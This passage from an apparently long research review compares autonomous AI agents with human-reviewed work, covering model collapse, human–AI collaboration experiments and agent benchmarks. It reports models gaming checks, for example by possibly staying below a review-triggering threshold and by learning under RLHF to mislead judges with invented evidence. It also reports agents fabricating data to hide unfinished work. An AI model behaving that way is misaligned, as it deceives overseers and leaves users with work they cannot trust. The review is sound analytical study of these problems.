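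Wang and colleagues also tried checking the answers on which two proxies disagreed most. This did slightly better overall, at 73.1%, but it used more checks than planned, and its gain per check was about the same as with random checking. The model may also have learned to stay just below the level of disagreement that triggered a check, but the evidence was too weak to be sure.

This supports Buterin in that more frequent feedback led to better output from the same model. It also suggests that people don't have to review everything to get much of the benefit. But the reviewers were AI models, and their judgements changed the model through training, whereas reviewing a deployed agent's work doesn't necessarily change the model.

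An agent whose model stays fixed doesn't undergo this kind of optimisation during a single job, but the same danger arises when it makes many attempts and keeps whatever scores best. An Automaton that writes 100 advertisements and keeps the one with the most clicks is doing best-of-n selection, with clicks as the proxy for quality. If only Automatons with large balances can afford to copy themselves, that also selects for whatever raises a balance, useful or not. How much quality suffers would depend on the number of attempts and on whether any bad option scores very well. No one has measured either for Automatons.

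### Loops with no one judging the output

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) removed judgement altogether. They connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes images. The generator drew a picture from a text, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next text. They ran 700 of these loops for 100 rounds each, starting from 100 very different texts and using seven settings for how random LLaVA's descriptions were.

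One loop began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Across all the loops, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music". Increasing the randomness or using other pairs of models didn't prevent it.

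This probably happens because each round passes on only a short description and never refers back to the original text. Once a description leaves out the peace deal, no later step can restore it, and the models fill the gap with whatever is common in their training data. The instruction to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms" may also have made lighthouses in storms more likely.

The convergence was less complete than it sounds, because the method that produced the 12 groups would sort almost any collection into groups, and the groups also included sport, food and animals. More importantly, no loop included a person, so the experiment can't show that a person would have prevented the convergence. Hintze and colleagues point out that stories also drift towards the familiar when people retell them from memory in a chain. In studies of people communicating through drawings, variety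 survived better when they could respond to each other. The cause may therefore be a lack of feedback from anyone or anything that knows the goal, rather than a lack of humans.

Most agents are less isolated. A coding agent can reread its instructions and run its program, and an error message gives it information the model didn't generate. The comparison fits best when an agent on a long job works from its own summaries of earlier work, since a requirement missing from one summary may be missing from all the later ones.

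### Training new models on old models' output

The models in those loops never changed. If developers train each new model on the previous one's output, the new model can permanently lose information. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. Rare information disappears first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 is about beekeeping, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions beekeeping, in which case the successor can't learn about it. Shumailov and colleagues proved for simple mathematical models that if each generation learns only from the one before, all variety eventually disappears.

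They also tested a small language model on Wikipedia text. Each generation trained on text the previous one had written, and they measured how well it predicted real text. Predictions got clearly worse when later generations saw none of the original data, but only slightly worse when each generation also saw a random 10% of it. The comparison is imperfect because the models that kept seeing some original data also trained for twice as many passes through the data.

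Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the internet adds to old text rather than replacing it. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous data, the error grew. When they added the new stories to all the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain this, because models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

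They explained this with a simple linear model. If new synthetic data replace the old data and the set stays the same size, each generation adds the same amount of error. If the new data replace the old but the set keeps growing, generation i adds about 1/i as much error as the first. If all the data are kept, it adds about 1/i² as much. After 100 generations, the total is about 100 times the first generation's error in the first case, 5.2 times in the second and 1.6 times in the third, where it never exceeds about 1.64 times however long the process runs. Real models don't always follow this pattern. An image model that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on faces still got slowly worse with accumulating data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

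Keeping a fixed set of decent examples in the training data protected the later models in this experiment from collapse. Those examples were the original stories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so the protection did not depend on human authorship.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data and finds the mixture worse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. Both results can be right despite seeming to conflict, because a model can be permanently somewhat worse without getting worse each time. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) stresses that a steady share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but not necessary.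 *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the real share approaches zero, though it also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens very quickly despite accumulation.

Another remedy is to filter the synthetic data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) describes filtering as essential for training on such data at scale. The filter, or verifier, doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a verifier keeps 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 82% of the answers it keeps are right. If it kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, the figure would stay at 60%, so the outcome depends on how well the verifier tells them apart. But a verifier is also a proxy, so if it always lets through the same kind of mistake, repeated filtering and training could make that mistake more common.

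Model collapse has little effect on the quality of an unreviewed agent's work today, because the agent's model doesn't learn from what the agent publishes unless someone trains it on that output. Later models could get worse if agents publish large amounts of low-quality output and developers train on it without filtering.

### When human ratings mislead

People make mistakes when they judge a model's answers, and a model trained on their approval can learn to exploit those mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long passages. People judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

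| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges' approval rose while the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained models backed up wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the tests the judges devised. For programming, Wen and colleagues based the reward on the two easiest tests for each problem rather than on direct human judgments, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

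They also trained models with the correct answers as the reward. Those models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the trouble lay in the quality of the feedback. (Developers now also train on tasks where a program can check the answer, which avoids this particular problem.)

These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but the figures in the table are poor evidence of how strong this effect is in ordinary training.

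Even without the bugs, the experiment would have shown only that hurried approval is a poor target for training. It didn't compare models with and without human feedback, so it would not have shown that less feedback is better. Hurried approval is also a weak check on an agent. In the earlier example of a $10 review, the reviewer caught 80% of errors and saved $16 per job on average. If the agent's mistakes looked convincing enough that the reviewer caught only half, the review would save $10, the same amount it cost.

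## Experiments that vary how much people take part

Since 2024, several experiments have compared agents working alone with agents helped by a real or simulated person, and in most of them the help seemed to improve the results. Yet *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 older experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Much of the difference between these findings comes from what the helpers knew and whether they could tell a good answer from a bad one.

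### Helpers who know what they want

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested how much it helps an agent to work with a person, who can supply information the agent can't look up, such as whether a traveller hates museums. Over 150 sessions, 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need worked with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o to plan trips, analyse tables of data or write the "related work" section of a research paper, which summarises earlier studies. The person and the agent shared a workspace, and either could search, edit or send a message at any time. An autonomous agent also did each job, using only the person's opening request.

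The participants then compared the two results and preferred the joint one for 86% of the travel plans, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the related-work sections.

Participants probably favoured work they had helped to shape, though this matters less for holiday planning, because the traveller is also the intended user. A bigger problem is that the two agents had different information. In the data analyses, people mainly contributed new questions as the work went on, which the autonomous agent never received. A longer opening request might have given it some of that advantage. Shao and colleagues also didn't weigh the improvement against the time people spent on it.

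Participants rated the collaboration 4.06 out of 5 for data analysis but only 3.06 for related work, where they had firm views on how to organise the papers and often had to give step-by-step instructions. In 65% of sessions the agent communicated badly, for example by not telling the person what it had done. Twenty professionals in each of two tasks also compared this free exchange with a version that forced person and agent to take turns, and 70% preferred the free exchange.

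Shao and colleagues also ran a larger comparison in which a language model played the user. It had private notes about the task, and each job had a limit of 30 steps. They tested four models as agents on all three tasks, for 12 comparisons. Among finished jobs, the better of their two collaborative designs scored higher than the autonomous agent in 11 of the 12. But the collaborative agents often finished fewer jobs, because they ignored messages or repeated themselves until they ran out of steps. If unfinished jobs count as zero, the collaborative agents score higher in only 5 of the 12 comparisons, and in none of the four on data analysis. Real participants finished every job because they pushed the agent until it was done.

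Using questions with known answers avoids bias from judges. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes tests that Microsoft researchers ran in April and May 2025 on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions may require searching the web, using code or reading files. One question asks for the check digit that a botanical database's ID number for an order of fungi would have if it were an ISBN. A program compares the agent's answer with the correct one.

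The agent, running on GPT-4o, got 30.3% of the questions right when it worked alone. The researchers then added a simulated user, also a language model, which commented on the agent's plan, helped when asked and gave the final answer if the agent didn't produce one. The score rose to 42.6% when o4-mini, a stronger model, played the user, and to 51.9% when GPT-4o played the user and a person had written a plan for each question.

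The 51.9% is limited evidence that a helper who knows more is valuable even if they are no cleverer than the agent, because the written plans often contained the answer. The simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 of the 162, and gave the answer away in 6% of the tasks where the agent did reply. The total improvement over the agent working alone was 35 tasks. *Magentic-UI* doesn't report how accurate the user's answers were, so most of the gain could have come from a user that had the answer in front of it.

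The researchers also watched 12 people use the agent to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices for the Seattle Aquarium. The participants often edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add their preferences. One participant noticed that the agent had assumed the user didn't live in Washington State when it looked up aquarium prices. An expert reviewer who knew nothing about the user could easily have missed this.

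### A useful comment or a second try

Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, advertises that human help increased agents' completion rates on simple projects "by up to 70%". The company has a commercial interest in this result because it plans to sell work that people and agents do together. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work for Upwork, explain how they measured the increase.

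One study used 322 simple, fixed-price jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do, such as translating a web page or compiling a spreadsheet. For each job, an expert freelancer wrote a checklist of 5 to 20 requirements. Agents running on three models attempted the jobs, and freelancers marked every requirement as passed or failed and added comments. The agents then used the comments to retry most of the jobs they had failed. A job counted as complete only if it met all the requirements labeled critical or important.

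| Model | Complete at first | Complete after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The advertised 70% is GPT-5's gain relative to its low starting point. The absolute gain with feedback was 11 to 14 percentage points.

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they never let the agents retry without comments, so they can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of a second try. The second try alone could explain much of the success on retries, since GPT-5 completed 19.6% of the jobs at first and 19.0% of the failed jobs it retried. It would explain all of it if every attempt at every job had the same chance of success, but failed jobs are harder than average, and as Zhao's figures on METR's tasks showed, repeated runs of an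 agent on the same task mostly succeed or fail together. The comments therefore probably helped, but the study can't show how much.

The freelancers also based their comments on the checklist that determined the score. One sample job that Upwork published is for a medical blog post whose topic is to follow later, yet its checklist requires a particular title and three mentions of a particular doctor. These details may have been in an attachment. *UpBench* also doesn't make clear whether the agents saw the checklist on their first try, because the pseudocode includes it among their inputs but the description of the agents does not. If they didn't see it, the comments gave them some of the scoring criteria.

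Upwork says its completion rate doesn't measure subjective qualities such as tone and style, so a job that passes the checklist may still not satisfy the client, and may be worse than what a professional would have delivered.

The agents were also weaker than those that companies use. They couldn't search the web, even though one sample job is to copy a list of banks from a website, and a reviewer's comments can't make up for that. With better tools, the agents would probably have completed more jobs alone. But Upwork also left out open-ended and complex work. Jobs as simple as the ones it tested make up less than 6% of its business, according to its press release, and agents might need more help with the rest.

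The trade article *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, from People Managing People, points out that the runs with human guidance took about four times as long, 14.5 minutes compared with 3.6. The reviewers were also among the best-rated freelancers on the site, so the study doesn't show what an ordinary reviewer would achieve.

Whether this help is worth buying depends on the price of the job. If a review costs $10 and raises GPT-5's chance of completing a job by 14 percentage points, it is worth buying when a completed job is worth more than about $71. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure is about $87. Both figures double if half of the gain came from the second try rather than the review. Nine in ten of Upwork's sample jobs paid between $10 and $200, so a review would have been worth buying for only some of them.

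### People who overrule a better machine

All the helpers described so far had some advantage over the agent, such as private knowledge, a stronger model or professional experience. Many of the people in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed had no such advantage. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. Typical tasks were classifying images or spotting fake reviews. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

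Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

In some experiments people alone did better than the AI alone, so the second figure doesn't show whether adding a person to an AI makes the results worse. Splitting the experiments by which did better alone gives a better indication. Where the AI did better, adding a person reduced performance (g = −0.54). Where people did better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46).

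Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. They had the same interface and the same kind of participants, and the AI was equally accurate on both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. Simple arithmetic shows why this is so important. If an AI is right with probability a, and a person spoils a share s of its right answers and fixes a share f of its wrong ones, then

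accuracy with the person = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

A person improves on the AI's results only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, f is the share of its mistakes that the person fixes, and s is the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. In the bird task, people must have fixed at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to reach 90% accuracy. In the hotel task, they must have spoiled at least 5.5% of its correct answers, and more if they also fixed some mistakes.

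This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. For a person who spoils 5% of the right answers:

| AI alone | Share of its mistakes the person has to fix to break even |
|---|---|
| 73% | 13.5% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible |

The earlier rule for when a review is worthwhile assumed that reviewers never damage correct work. A reviewer who sometimes does can be worse than none, even if the review takes no time or money. People who approve an agent's steps without reading them only waste time, since they neither damage nor fix anything.

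Most of these experiments didn't involve agents or anything like them. The person in these experiments made the final decision, so nothing corrected their errors. Feedback to an agent doesn't have to be final, since a coding agent, for example, can follow a reviewer's suggestion, run the tests, and find that the suggestion broke something.

### Whether reviewers can learn

People may also have done badly because the experiments gave them little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the review. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practising first or being told which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people were told.

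When people received information about the outcome, the combination of human and AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without that information, it did slightly worse (g = −0.17). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no information about the outcome, the combination did clearly worse (g = −0.31), but with both it tended to do better (g = 0.30). An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so perhaps people need to see some explained answers turn out wrong before they can use explanations well.

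Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative. None of the studies randomly assigned people to find out the outcome, so the studies that told them may have differed from the others in other ways. If the pattern is real, people would learn to review well where results arrive quickly. They would have less chance to learn where results take years, which is where Catalini and colleagues expect checking to cost most.

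People can also contribute without seeing the AI's answer. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined both were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI systems made different kinds of errors.

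Combining judgements helps only when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they all make the same mistakes. A clinician who sees the AI's diagnosis before forming their own may adopt its mistakes. The study pooled separate diagnoses, so it doesn't show how well clinicians would do after seeing an AI's advice. But it suggests asking them for their own diagnosis first, at least where avoiding an error matters more than saving time.

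### Making something instead of choosing

About 85% of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, whereas an agent usually produces a document, a program or a picture. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone in the fixed-option tasks (g = −0.27), but somewhat better in tasks that involved making something (g = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

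Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because people can divide creative work with the AI. For example, someone who knows what a picture should look like can leave the details to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer. If this is the reason, decisions should also improve when the person and the AI handle separate parts. Only three of the experiments divided decisions this way, and their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to show whether it helps.

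Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, show that the results of creative work can be uneven. In October 2024 they randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with another person or an agent running on GPT-4o. The teams had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. The agent could write text, choose pictures and generate new ones, but only the person could submit an advertisement. A separate group of 1,168 people rated the advertisements.

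People with an AI partner submitted 50% more advertisements each. Their text was better by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but their images were worse by about 0.1 points, and their advertisements were more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did equally well. The margin of error runs from about 6% fewer clicks for AI teams to 4% more, so a large difference is unlikely.

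This experiment compared people who had an AI partner with people who had a human one. It had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show what the remaining person contributed. The differences among the people with an AI partner are more informative. Those who left more of the writing to the agent produced better text, but their images were no better, and their advertisements were more like everyone else's. People chose how much to delegate, so something else about them may explain these differences. But the results fit the idea that a person should step back where the model is stronger and stay involved where it is weaker. They also suggest that a collection of advertisements can become repetitive even when each one is good. Ratings of single advertisements miss this repetitiveness, which is part of what people dislike about slop.

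Another advertising experiment, by Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose, seems to support leaving people out altogether. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, they compared advertisements by human experts, the same advertisements edited by AI, and advertisements made entirely by AI. In a field test on Google's advertising network, the entirely AI-made advertisements got up to 19% more clicks than the experts'. The edited ones did no better than the originals.

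In this experiment the AI edited people's work, and nobody reviewed or corrected the AI's output. The result therefore doesn't prove that human involvement makes AI output worse. Testing the value of human feedback would need another group of advertisements in which a designer picked the best of the AI's attempts or asked it for changes.

The edited advertisements probably failed because the AI had to work around parts of an existing picture. Lee and colleagues found that viewers thought these advertisements looked less realistic, and The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* gives examples of the edits, such as replacing a background or a face. An AI that has to fit a new background around an existing shampoo bottle has less freedom than one that designs the whole picture. Human input can therefore do harm if it constrains the wrong things in advance.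 *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same pattern a year earlier, so the image models were early ones, and newer models may be better at editing.

Clicks are only a proxy for quality, and they also depend on how viewers believe an advertisement was made. Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) reports in its abstract that disclosing the use of AI reduced effectiveness by up to 31.5%. A judge who knows that an AI worked alone may likewise rate its output lower.

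### As models get stronger

Newer models have overtaken all the ones in these experiments. Even Ju and Aral's paper, revised in October 2026, is about people working with a model from 2024. We can therefore infer little about current agents from the sizes of the gains, but the results give some idea of which kinds of help will last.

Feedback can raise an agent's completion rate by no more than the share of jobs it fails. In the Upwork study, Claude Sonnet 4 started with the highest completion rate and gained the fewest percentage points, even though it passed a larger share of the jobs it retried than the other two models. A model that failed only 5% of jobs could gain at most 5 points, so if each review cost $10, even perfect feedback would pay for itself only if a completed job was worth more than $200, which is above the price of most of Upwork's sample jobs.

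Help with reasoning is probably the easiest kind to replace. In *Magentic-UI*, GPT-4o got 42.6% of the GAIA questions right with o4-mini advising it. When the agent ran on o4-mini and worked alone, it got 42.5% right on a separate set of 300 GAIA questions. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the stronger model seems to have been about as useful doing the work as giving advice on it.

A stronger model still can't work out where a family lives or whether they hate museums unless someone tells it, but it can ask. With the simulated user that had the written plans, the agent in *Magentic-UI* asked for help in only 10% of tasks, and about once in each of those. It still got almost half of the tasks wrong, and might have done better by asking more often. To give less feedback without lowering quality, people would need agents that detect when they lack information that only the user has.

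## Agent work scored by machine tests and by people

Few experiments have compared the same agent with more and less human help. More often, researchers let an agent work alone, score the result with an automatic test, and then have experts judge it too. The difference between the two scores estimates how much quality is lost when no person checks the work, because the test alone would have accepted work that the experts rejected. It doesn't show how much of that loss a person could have prevented.

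### Code that passes its tests

Software suits this comparison because programmers routinely write tests for their code. When someone proposes a change to a shared project (a "pull request"), the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version, and they usually want more than code that works.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) follows up on an earlier METR experiment in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools, even though AI did well on coding benchmarks. METR had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks alone. The tasks came from two large projects and had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each. METR scored the attempts with hidden tests that people had written for their own solutions. The agent passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read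 15 of the attempts and found none ready to merge.

| Fault | Attempts that passed the tests (4) | Attempts that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor code | 50% | 64% |

The attempts that passed had much the same faults as those that failed, apart from the core function. Four attempts is a very small sample, but a test of whether code works is evidently a poor guide to whether it is documented.

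These attempts still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the passing ones mergeable, while the original maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours per task. METR's average of 42 minutes across all attempts implies about 48 minutes for the failing ones, so even those might have saved a developer some time if reading them took less than half an hour. METR calls the estimates very rough, and its researchers did not maintain the projects.

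In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 patches (proposed changes) by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. This standard benchmark contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, and the maintainers came from three of them. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

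Maintainers also disagree with each other, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before it. Even with the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

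The correction is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. A raw score of 34% would be corrected to 62% at the low end of that range and 42% at the high end. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Some reviewers may also have recognised the human patches, which were already part of the project, and accepted too many of them as a result. That would make the corrected gap too large.

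The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches passed the tests but had bugs or didn't solve the problem. Others solved it but broke other code in the project. The mildest reason was poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for failure changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

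METR also converted the scores into the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on test scores and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Anyone who used the 50-minute figure to decide how much work to leave unsupervised would greatly overestimate what the agent can do on these projects, although smaller projects with lower standards might accept more of its work.

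Tests can also reject valid solutions. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found one problem where the tests had done this. In a review of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because they were written to confirm one particular change. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

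It is unclear whether the gap is closing. In METR's data, test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, but the difference mostly disappears among models that were the best of their time. A response on the forum LessWrong, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, questions whether the maintainers' scores show a steady rise at all. Five models are too few to settle this, and all five are now old. A much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, still often fell short on FrontierCode, a newer benchmark meant to measure whether code is fit to merge, not just whether it works. It succeeded on 51.8% of a set of 150 tasks and 13.4% of the 50 hardest, according to AI Beat (2026).

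### Complete freelance projects

A patch is a small piece of work with an unusually good automatic test. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on whole projects that have no such test, in fields including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. They collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly through Upwork. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

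Each agent worked alone from the client's brief and any accompanying files. Three evaluators then compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. This is a reason to be careful with Upwork's own study, which scored agents by checklist.

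The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about 6 of the 240. The projects it completed successfully were fairly cheap, worth about $290 each compared with an average of $600. Evaluators judged 46% of the agents' work to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, while 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and some work had several of these faults. Failures included a video that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Agents did best at editing audio, making images, writing reports and coding interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues blame many failures on the agents' inability to check their own work, especially when this meant looking at something, such as a building from several angles.

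The evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time.

Scores have risen quickly since. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update by one of the index's creators in July 2026, gives these results:

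| Agent's model | Share of projects completed |
|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 (Manus) | 2.5% |
| Previous leader (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The Decoder gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, a difference of about one project. The three newest models also had better software around them, so the improvement is partly due to that software. But nobody added any human feedback, so a sixfold rise in about eight months is good evidence for the view that better agents will make up for its absence. Companies have released stronger models since July.

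The rise in the success rate also reduces the time needed to find acceptable work. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project. At a success rate of 2.5%, someone would have to spend 7.6 hours checking agents' work to find one acceptable project, about two-thirds of the 11.5 hours a professional typically needs to do one. At 15.8%, it takes about 1.2 hours. A real client would probably need longer, because the evaluators had a professional's finished version to compare with.

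The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, where human feedback presumably matters most. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that agents could take over whole professions. The index also has no condition in which a client commented on a draft, so it measures the quality of unaided work but not how much feedback would improve it.

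### Fast, cheap and partly invented

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared how people and agents did the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents tried to solve almost everything by writing code, even visual tasks such as design, where people used ordinary programs with menus and buttons. The agents took 88% less time than people and cost 90% to 96% less, but their work was worse, and they often hid its shortcomings by inventing data or misusing advanced tools.

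At those prices, an agent does a $100 job for $4 to $10. A firm could pay a person to check and repair the work thoroughly and still save money. But invented data makes checking more expensive. Suppose an agent adding up receipts can't read some of them and fills in plausible amounts. The spreadsheet looks complete and the total is arithmetically correct. A reviewer can discover the problem only by going back to the receipts, which is most of the original job. If the agent had left those cells blank, the work would be just as unfinished, but a reviewer would spot the problem in seconds.

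### From a correct proof to the right proof

An autonomous agent can prove the wrong thing even in mathematics, which should suit such agents because a proof is either right or wrong. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., January 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Google DeepMind ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 of the candidate solutions that remained after the AI's own checks.

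| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Candidate solutions that mathematicians graded | 200 |
| Correct | 63 |
| Correct and answered the question Erdős meant | 13 |

The AI's own checking had therefore let through 137 wrong solutions, more than two thirds of the total. Of the 63 correct solutions, 50 were useless because they answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask. A problem's written statement may leave out a condition that any specialist would assume, and the problem can become trivial without it. A computer proof checker could have caught the 137 errors, but it would have accepted the 50 if its version of the problem contained the same misreading.

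Mathematicians had already published solutions to most of the last 13. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Aletheia solved four open problems by itself. That is one for every 50 solutions the mathematicians graded, so if each grading took an hour, a new result took about 50 hours of expert time. The same review describes another case from that month, in which GPT-5.2 Pro produced computer-checked proofs of several Erdős problems. Its proof of number 397 was correct, but the problem wasn't open, because it had been a question on a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

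AI has since done much harder mathematics, so these proportions are out of date. Later in 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, which concerned how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart (*An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37*, 2026). On 1 August, OpenAI released solutions by its model Astra to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with computer-checked proofs. AI is also unlikely to prove the wrong statement when a problem is this prominent, because specialists know exactly what the question is.

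Large volumes of output still create work for reviewers. OpenAI released another collection of results on 6 October, with computer-checkable versions of many, but not all, of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

### Unaided research tasks at OpenAI

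OpenAI has also estimated how often its agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them. It published a first account in September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and a second in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November estimates of how often agents finished without human intervention:

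| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

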